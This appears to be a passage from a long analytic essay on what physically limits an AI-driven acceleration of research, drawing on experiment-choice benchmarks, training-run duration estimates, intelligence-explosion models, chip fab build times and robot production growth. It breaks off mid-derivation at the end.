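Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Yudkowsky and Soares credit people who kept finding and removing bottlenecks. Much of the gain came in 1999 and 2000, when laboratories used faster machines to produce most of a first draft.

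The project shows how much people can speed up a measurement, but nobody deduced any large part of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, so specifying it takes up to two bits per letter, or six billion bits in all. The machines of the 1990s read at most about 1,000 letters, or 2,000 bits, at a time. By the information limit, the project needed at least three million readings. It made tens of millions, because the pieces had to overlap and the machines made errors.

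None of these readings depended on the result of another, so laboratories could run huge numbers of them in parallel. But about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing when the project ended in 2003. Much of the missing part was so repetitive that scientists couldn't tell where the short pieces belonged. They finished the genome in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

### What a falling apple can't reveal

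titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to Yudkowsky's story in 2023. The main objection is that many theories fit a few frames of video equally well. A falling apple might show that all masses attract each other, but the ground might instead push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. If two theories predict the same frames, the frames give no information about which is right, however well someone analyses them.

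Two falling apples attract each other, but so weakly that they seem to fall side by side without moving closer, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure such a small force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment, with lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a case that kept out draughts. As titotal points out, nobody could carry out this kind of experiment by accident.

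More frames wouldn't help much either, because once a viewer knows that the apple accelerates steadily, a 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20. The post also includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that doesn't model general relativity.

Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely. That claim seems wrong, since simpler theories explain the frames just as well. The weaker claim, that general relativity would be somewhere on the AI's list of candidate theories, is much easier to defend. Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. But if general relativity is only one theory on a long list, someone still has to do the experiments that rule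 out the others.

### Known laws and unknown facts

A real AI could learn the laws of physics from a textbook instead of deducing them from an apple, but using the laws is harder. Computational physicists often want to know a material's *band gap*, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which affects things like the colour of an LED. Physicists have known the relevant equation since 1926. But to solve it exactly for 28 electrons, on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

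Physicists therefore use approximations. One fast method often gives band gaps less than half the true size. In a 2006 comparison, a much slower and more accurate method was still off by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. An AI may well find better approximations, as AlphaFold did for protein shapes by learning from measured examples. Nobody knows how much better the approximations can get. For a material that already exists, measuring the band gap may be quicker than calculating it, and can take less than a day.

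Even a perfect method of calculation would need facts about the specific thing being studied, such as which impurities are in a block of silicon or which mutations are in a patient's tumour. These facts can't be derived from the laws of physics alone, so someone has to measure them, though one good measurement may be enough.

### Evidence from AI research

The clearest direct test so far used computer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The tested model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI did the programming. The tested model had one chip and up to 40 hours of computing time, and could run only one experiment at a time.

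Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. They measured efficiency by dividing the computing time the human needed to reach a given score by the computing time the model needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best humans. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

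If a model saved as much time in a laboratory, the 30 weeks of waiting in the first section's example project would fall to about 13. The gain may also grow quickly, because the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

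Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model could use its waiting time better. They had an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model began writing down predicted results and reasons to stop an experiment early. Its measured efficiency rose by 38 per cent, but the measurement was too imprecise to rule out zero gain.

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance, whereas the best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn found no method with a truly new component in the models' 540 final submissions, or in the human submissions. The tasks also did not test whether models can choose worthwhile problems. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals.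 The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other humans.

There are reasons to doubt that the 2.3-fold gain would carry over to a wet laboratory, where people work with chemicals and living things. The tasks in *TasteVal* had a clear score, which usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models became about half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could have been chance. A biologist often has no such score and may not know whether a bad result came from a wrong idea, a contaminated sample or a faulty instrument.

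### Evidence from chemistry and biology

Results from laboratory science are less encouraging. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tested AI models on 52 problems from the records of real laboratories. The models had the notebooks and data that the scientists had at the time, and could request new experiments. A separate AI supplied the results from the laboratory's later records or from calculations based on its data.

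The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 points out of 100. Replaying what the scientists eventually did earned 97.8, though with the benefit of hindsight. When Wan and Zhu allowed no new experiments, neither of the two models they tried solved any of the problems, partly because the scoring required evidence from new experiments. But when they asked Opus 5.5 for the answers without any data, it worked out only two.

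Many of the failures came from poor reasoning. Opus 5.5 most often went wrong by accepting an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In one problem, a measurement of sugar in oysters came out about 30 per cent too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the smallest transfer, which delivered only about 70 per cent of the sample. In 13 of its 21 failed attempts, Opus 5.5 left more than a tenth of its experiment budget unused. Doubling the budget for the other eight led to a solution in only two. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a better reasoner could have solved more of these problems with the same experiments.

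Models can also be bad at deciding when to repeat a noisy test. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 simulated measurements to find the best of 160,000 protein-like sequences. Three used 75 to 94 per cent of their measurements to retest sequences, while another often relied on a single lucky reading. All five chose a worse sequence than a simple fixed rule did. With data from real proteins, the results were mixed, and one model may have beaten the rule. The models had no tools, so they couldn't write a program like EDBO to do the statistics.

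A good enough reasoner could skip an experiment by predicting its result. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could rank chemical reactions, materials or proteins by their performance in real experiments. A perfect ranking scored 1 and a random one scored 0 on average. The best model scored 0.478 on the published experiments. In a typical attempt, an agent put about 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-6 Astra did no better when it worked nearly five times as long. The researchers left out easy trends and favoured tasks that were hard for GPT-6 Astra, so models would probably do better on ordinary experiments.

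Accuracy depended heavily on the question. In one unpublished set of experiments, every agent scored at least 0.89 when ranking battery solvents by how well they conducted electricity once a salt had been dissolved in them, so a laboratory could have skipped that experiment. It would still have needed to measure the range of voltages the solutions could withstand, because no agent scored above 0.07 when ranking mostly the same solutions by that property.

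It would be hard to tell the two cases apart by asking more AI agents. Their rankings were more like each other than like the real results, so a thousand instances could easily agree on the same wrong prediction.

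## How much do training runs slow AI's improvement of itself?

Most experiments in AI research run entirely on computers, and none involve cells or patients. The longest waits usually come from training new models, which has recently taken about three months for the largest. If an AI system invents a better training method, nobody gets a smarter model from it until they finish training one.

Training time matters for forecasts of a *software intelligence explosion*, a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems make further improvements faster, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. If every improvement required a three-month training run, progress might accelerate much more slowly.

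### Why a training run takes time

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The training software measures the model's errors on one batch of text, calculates how to change each parameter to reduce them, and changes all the parameters slightly before starting on the next batch. Each update depends on the parameters from the previous one, so the updates form a long chain of serial dependencies. Each update also contains a shorter chain, because each of the model's many layers uses the output of the one before.

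More chips can process a larger batch at once, which gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters. The benefit fades as batches grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research for how much one update improves the model when the batch contains b tokens:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_c/b)

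The maximum is what an infinitely large batch would achieve, and b_c is the *critical batch size*, beyond which extra text brings rapidly diminishing returns. If every update follows this formula, the number of updates is proportional to 1 + b_c/b and the total amount of text to b + b_c:

| Batch size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Text processed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
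| One tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 times | 101 times |

A company that raises its batch size from the critical size to ten times that needs about ten times as many chips to process each batch in the same time, but the larger batch cuts the number of updates by only 45 per cent.

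The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because detecting the smaller errors that remain takes more text. Nobody is sure how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a millionfold increase in training compute, the total calculation in a run, raises it about tenfold. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a relationship in which the same increase would raise it almost a hundredfold.

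### The shortest possible run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated how quickly a company could train a model if it had unlimited chips. The main operation in training is multiplying two tables of numbers. On one common Nvidia chip, this took at least 4.5 millionths of a second, however small the tables were. Messages between chips add a similar delay, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine millionths of a second for each multiplication. A typical large model needs about 400 multiplications in a row for every update, which takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second.

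They assumed batches of four million tokens and a total of 20 tokens of text for each parameter. The shortest possible run is then

minimum time = 0.0036 seconds × (20 × number of parameters / 4,000,000)

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A model with more parameters also needs more text, so its training compute grows with the square of its size, while the minimum time grows only in proportion to its size. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore makes the shortest possible run ten times as long:

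| Training compute | Shortest possible run |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 hours |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | About 2 days |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | About 6 days |
| 10³¹ FLOP | About 2 months |

The minimum training time reaches three months at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say this compute limit could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, so the times in the table could be wrong by a factor of three to ten. Larger batches or models with fewer layers would shorten these times.

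Chips become inefficient long before a run gets this short, because they spend too much time moving data. In the baseline estimate for Nvidia's H100 chip, a three-month run starts to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the same square-root rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish in as little as a week without losing efficiency.

Runs of that size have mostly taken longer than a week because companies didn't have enough chips or used them for other work. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need 29 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and 450,000 need about six days. More AI instances can't remove this shortage of chips, because they need chips too.

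These estimates leave out *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever worked. A model writes its answers one token at a time, and the software can't score an attempt until it ends. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and the model needs 500 updates, each based on new attempts. The training takes 500 hours, or about three weeks, even if a million attempts run side by side. Developers can save some time by starting new attempts before the latest update is ready, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

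### How long companies choose to train

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed 38 leading language models released after 2020 and found that training runs had become about 1.4 times as long each year. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects economic pressures to stop runs from getting longer once they reach about nine months, probably around 2027.

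The reason is that a company can gain by waiting. Suppose it wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it starts training early, its chips have more time to work, but if it starts later, it can use better chips and better training methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at time T achieves an effective amount of compute proportional to

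e^(gS) × (T − S)

This is largest when the run lasts

T − S = 1/g

Starting a year-long training run one day later loses 1/365 of the training time. The delay is worthwhile if chips and methods improve by more than 1/365 in that day.

Epoch AI estimates that each year the computing power a dollar can buy grows 1.35-fold and training methods become three times as efficient. The combined growth rate is ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.4, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends the largest runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

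Faster progress lowers this ceiling on how long a training run should last. If methods became six times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be 5.7 months. If they became twice as efficient every *month*, it would be about six weeks. An intelligence explosion would therefore give companies a strong reason to shorten their runs.

Companies don't have to follow this formula. They may release a model early to beat a rival, and those that rent chips can wait and then use a very large number of them briefly. Both lead to shorter runs. Being able to add new chips partway through a run favors longer ones. In Sevilla and colleagues' calculation, which uses older growth rates, it raises the best length from 6.5 months to 10.2.

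Companies rarely publish the length of their training runs, so the trend for 2026 is hard to check. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong comment, gives outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. If run lengths had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year from three months in early 2025, they would have reached about five months by late 2026. The largest runs may therefore have stopped getting longer well below the ceiling, though a forum comment is weak evidence.

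### Retraining during an intelligence explosion

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined how much these runs would delay an intelligence explosion. Davidson measured software progress in doublings, where one doubling means that a company can get the same performance from half as much compute.

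Davidson's best guess is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of improvement doubles. The number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a second step to each cycle of progress, and the pace doubles only when both steps take half as long.

Suppose a cycle has nine months of research followed by three months of training. Five software doublings make the AI researchers productive enough to do the research in four and a half months. The company then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, cutting training to six weeks. The whole cycle now takes six months instead of twelve. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six software doublings instead of five, or 20 per cent more. If one doubling had been enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two, so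 it would slow progress most in the most extreme forecasts.

This reasoning assumes that halving the compute also halves the training time. Latency limits don't prevent that at first, since even a run of 10²⁹ FLOP could in principle finish in about six days. But a smaller training job uses a very large group of chips less efficiently, so each halving of compute may save somewhat less than half the time.

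Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models, in which retraining caused a much longer delay. The models start just after a company has used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train the first AI able to do all AI research. Without retraining, all the compute goes into finding better software, which improves the AI immediately. With retraining, half the compute goes into finding better software and half into training the AI further with the latest methods.

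Early improvements have little effect in the second version because they make only new training more efficient, and the AI has already had 100 days of training. Its total effective training, which gives more weight to newer, more efficient training, is only 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days and 2.5 times after 100. After 200 days it is 13 times the starting value, and the AI's productivity has risen with it.

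The equations eventually give infinite progress. A real explosion would reach some other limit first, but the time to infinity gives a way to compare the versions:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with a 100-day first run | Months with a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

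Davidson's main example uses three doublings, and retraining lengthens the explosion from five months to 16. With 4.3 doublings, the row closest to the best guess of five, retraining lengthens it from eight months to 27.

The 20 per cent delay and the threefold delay come from different assumptions about what happens before AI takes over all the research. In the simple argument, companies gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up. In the spreadsheet, software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but training runs still take 100 days. In the example cycle, speeding up research tenfold cuts it from nine months to about four weeks. Training then adds nine days if it has also sped up tenfold, but three months if it hasn't, which is much longer than the research takes.

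The spreadsheet is therefore a better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the simple argument is better if the change is gradual. Companies haven't yet shortened their runs as the simple argument assumes. Epoch AI found that runs were getting longer, but companies had less reason to shorten them at the time. If software efficiency doubled every month, the best length would be about six weeks, less than half the length of a 100-day run.

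The retraining version of the spreadsheet has only half as much compute for research, so some of the delay may come from slower research rather than from waiting. If halving the compute halved the speed of research throughout, that alone would stretch the five-month explosion to ten months, leaving six of the 16 months for the wait. Davidson didn't separate the two effects.

### The compute objection

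A shortage of compute could slow an intelligence explosion even if training runs were very short. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and building more chips takes much longer than copying an AI. If a company increased its research workforce a thousandfold without adding chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power, and most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

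The usual reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can train a small model with half the compute, they can test twice as many ideas on the same chips. AI may also choose experiments better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*. The reply is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale. A company with enough chips for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year can still do only four, however efficient its software becomes.

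The benefit of many improvements depends on scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. In the past, companies often found a method and then used it in much larger runs, which increased its benefit. They couldn't do this during a software intelligence explosion because they would have roughly the same chips throughout.

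Forecasts based on past progress may therefore be too optimistic. Many models divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the labour and compute that go into research. If this ratio is greater than one, progress accelerates. In another of Davidson's examples, a company uses three times as much compute as the year before and finds its new methods 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale, they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient. Using the lower figure reduces the ratio by about a quarter, enough to bring a ratio of 1.2 below one but not a ratio of two. Davidson expects the real effect to be small because companies probably measure progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow, but only the companies have the data to check this.

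### Ways around full retraining

Companies can reduce the number of pretraining runs by improving models they already have. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on a broad measure of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025 came after pretraining, since GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text.

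According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning. Long pretraining runs evidently didn't prevent rapid progress in this period, though reinforcement learning also involves waiting and may give smaller gains once a company has made the easiest ones.

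Small experiments let researchers test ideas without waiting for a large run. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a tiny language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At the new speed, a researcher could run about 1,000 tests in a row in one day. Developers later used one method from the contest, the Muon optimizer, to train the much larger Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Other methods may fail at larger scales, so companies still need some large runs.

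Continued training avoids starting from scratch. Davidson's 16-month result already includes it, since the AI in the spreadsheet keeps the benefits of its first 100 days. A company can't always continue training an old model, because a very different model design may have no place for the old parameters.

Some improvements, such as better instructions, better tools and ways of running a model on fewer chips, need no training and take effect almost at once. Davidson left these out of the retraining model, so if their effect is large, an explosion could go faster than the table indicates. Research can also continue during a training run, although a method found halfway through may not be usable until the next one.

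### Evidence from 2026

Two AI companies published measurements of their pretraining progress in late 2026. They reported *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models on code from the company's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 14 per cent a year after it.

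Long training runs didn't stop pretraining from speeding up. But the loss curve doesn't show how long each run took, or how much of the improvement came from larger runs rather than better methods. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model released around March 2026 and followed it with larger runs on chips it already had. That would be a one-time gain. Five or six months between the main models would also leave enough time for runs of three to four months.

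The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this. Two broad measures of capability show no similar break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

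Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives more direct evidence about the size of training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced models of their time, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

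This makes short runs look more realistic. With 100,000 chips, Anthropic could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, as in Davidson's 30-day case. Davidson's spreadsheet starts with a run a thousand times larger, on enough chips to do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week. If the first AI able to do all AI research needs only about 10²⁶ FLOP of training, retraining could be a much smaller obstacle than the 16-month result suggests. But a company might use the same chips to train a bigger model instead, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

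Anthropic hasn't said how long its training runs take. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The dates could mean that a training run now takes only a month or two, but Anthropic could also have trained the three at the same time or developed one from another.

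## How fast can factories, chips and robots be built up?

Retraining slows progress that comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems need more chips or have to do physical work, someone has to build chip factories and robots, which usually takes longer than a training run. But factories can make the parts for more factories, so output can grow quickly even when each one takes a long time to build.

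### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). The same factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

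| Loop | Main wait | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to change the factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. Each probability is for one loop on its own and leaves out obstacles such as regulation and war. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Chip production has the highest probability because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots' design raises output further.

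The wait in the chip technology loop depends on the invention. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but one new chip makes little difference to the world's computing power. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, so it would take roughly a year to make as many new chips as already existed. A better printing machine takes longer to have an effect, because ASML first has to build it and a chipmaker has to install it.

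Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. If automating software research produces very capable AI within months, that AI could find faster ways to build factories before the slower loops begin. Otherwise, growth through new factories might start at about the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024 and take years to speed up.

### Building a chip factory

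Taiwan builds chip factories, or *fabs*, faster than almost anywhere else. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, says on its page *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* that a fab there takes 19 months on average from permits and design to handover. In a talk reported by TechSpot, Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz gave much longer times for Europe and the United States. *US chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*, from Tom's Hardware, gives averages for the 2010s.

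| Region | Average in the 2010s | Exyte's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 21 months | 19 months |
| China | 22 months | – |
| Europe | – | 34 months |
| United States | 30 months | 38 months |

Institutions and experience probably explain most of the gap. American builders needed only about 22 months to build a fab in the 1990s and 2000s. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American crews not building around the clock. Blaschitz said that Taiwanese builders put up fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half the usual detail. AI could plausibly supply some of this experience elsewhere by planning the work and finding mistakes in a simulated fab before construction begins.

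Getting far below 19 months would be harder. Building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If robots could do this work as well as people and never stopped, 16,000 of them could put in 35 million hours in three months. The world made about that many humanoid robots in 2025. But concrete would still need time to harden, and the robots would soon be waiting for equipment. A large fab contains about 2,000 production machines, and equipment accounts for over 80 per cent of a fab's cost. Isaacs (2025) told the US Senate that there are more than 50 types of specialised chipmaking equipment, most with hundreds or thousands of subsystems. The companies that make these machines would have to expand their own factories, and so would their suppliers.

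### From the first wafer to full output

A finished fab still needs time to produce its first chips. It makes them on thin discs of silicon called *wafers*, and each wafer goes through more than 1,000 steps, according to the American chip industry's trade association (SIA, 2025). You On AI Field Guide's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint* puts the time from bare wafer to finished chip at about three months.

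Many of the first chips don't work. The share that do is called the *yield*, and a simple formula relates it to the size of the chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal flaws per unit of area. For a large AI chip of 8 square centimetres, 0.4 flaws per square centimetre give a yield of only 4 per cent. Halving the flaws raises the yield to 20 per cent, halving them again raises it to 45, and a third halving raises it to 67. (Real AI chips do better than this because designers include spare circuits.)

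Engineers find many flaws only when they test finished chips. They then change the process, start new wafers and wait again. If each three-month cycle halved the number of flaws, raising the yield from 4 to 67 per cent would take nine months. This period of rising output is called the *ramp-up*.

All three levers from the first section can shorten it. Engineers can try different settings on different wafers in the same cycle, which reduces the number of rounds. They can inspect wafers after individual steps, or run test wafers through only a few steps, to get some results in days. They can also perfect a process in an old fab while builders finish the new one. Intel has long copied its processes from one fab to another this way, down to small details. Without that head start, a Taiwanese fab in this example would need 19 months for building, three for the first wafers and nine for learning,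 or 31 months in all.

### Robots and wartime production

Robots are much easier to make than advanced chips. Epoch AI's Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. They assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion, and did not count the help new robots could give in building more robots.

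One estimate is that, with unlimited money, a robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The usual time in China is 10 to 12 months, though Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. Western companies could save time by converting existing car plants, which takes six to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest. With enough crews and equipment, builders could put up all 20 in about the time it takes to build one.

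Denain and Rivière also looked at how much faster production grew after past surges in demand:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold |
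| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Across all cases, the multiple ranged from about 1.2 for drones to 4.65 for rubber. Four-legged robots offer the most reliable baseline, since factories produced 81,000 of them in 2025 and output was doubling every 10 months. A surge like those in the table would shorten the doubling time to between five and eight months.

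Even in wartime, the first large increase in production took years. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to grow from almost nothing, despite huge government funding. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and didn't reach about one bomber an hour until 1944. Drone makers in Ukraine expanded faster because they could start in small workshops without waiting for large factories.

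The scarcest robot parts are high-precision *reducers*, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid in the study needs six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if they all went to humanoids. The supply of a second type would also be enough for 500,000 robots a year. Making reducers doesn't require the cleanrooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. More dexterous robot hands would use many more reducers, but robots may be useful with simple grippers.

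They estimate the following yearly production rates for the end of 2030, assuming that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027:

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

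Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which leaves only about two years of fast growth in humanoids. In the scenario, the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand surges, so reaching the middle range of 5 to 10 million three years later means doubling output every six to eight months. AI managers could probably speed up planning, purchasing and training, but they couldn't remove the wait for the first new factories.

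### Can a robot economy double in a year?

Growth could continue for much longer if robots did all the work of building more robots, factories and power plants. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output roughly every year using today's technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The calculation is in the first part of a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

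The simplest example is an economy that makes only one good, a machine that makes more machines. Suppose producing a dollar of output a year requires a stock of 50 cents' worth of machines, uses up 50 cents' worth of materials and wears out 10 cents' worth of machines. The remaining 40 cents of output buys new machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.40/0.50, or 0.8 a year. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is (ln 2)/g, which here is about 10 months.

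Binder does the same for 398 American industries. The data come from *input-output tables*, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. If x is the list of all the industries' outputs, steady growth requires

(I − A − D)x = gKx

Here A is the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, D is the replacements for worn-out capital, K is the stock of buildings and machines each industry needs, and I is the identity matrix. The left side is the output that remains after materials and replacements, and the right side is what the industries need to grow. Only one growth rate lets every industry expand together, and no faster rate can last.

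Robots and computers replace the workers in this economy. A robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year. If the robot costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The whole economy takes longer than that to double, because it also has to build the mines, power plants and machine shops that supply the robot factories.

If factories run day and night, with breaks for maintenance, the growth rate falls as Binder adds more costs:

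| Costs added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment only | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Goods for people to consume | 0.32 | 26 months |

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume. Countries in an arms race might reinvest far more and grow faster. The cost of robots and computing also matters more than Binder suggests. The August article says a tenfold increase in this cost would not significantly affect growth, but in the earlier calculation it cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18.

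### What construction lags do to growth

A lag slows this kind of growth because the machines that start work today came from the smaller economy of some time ago. In the one-good economy, output was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL) when the machines left the factory, where L is the lag. If the growth rate without any lag is g₀, then

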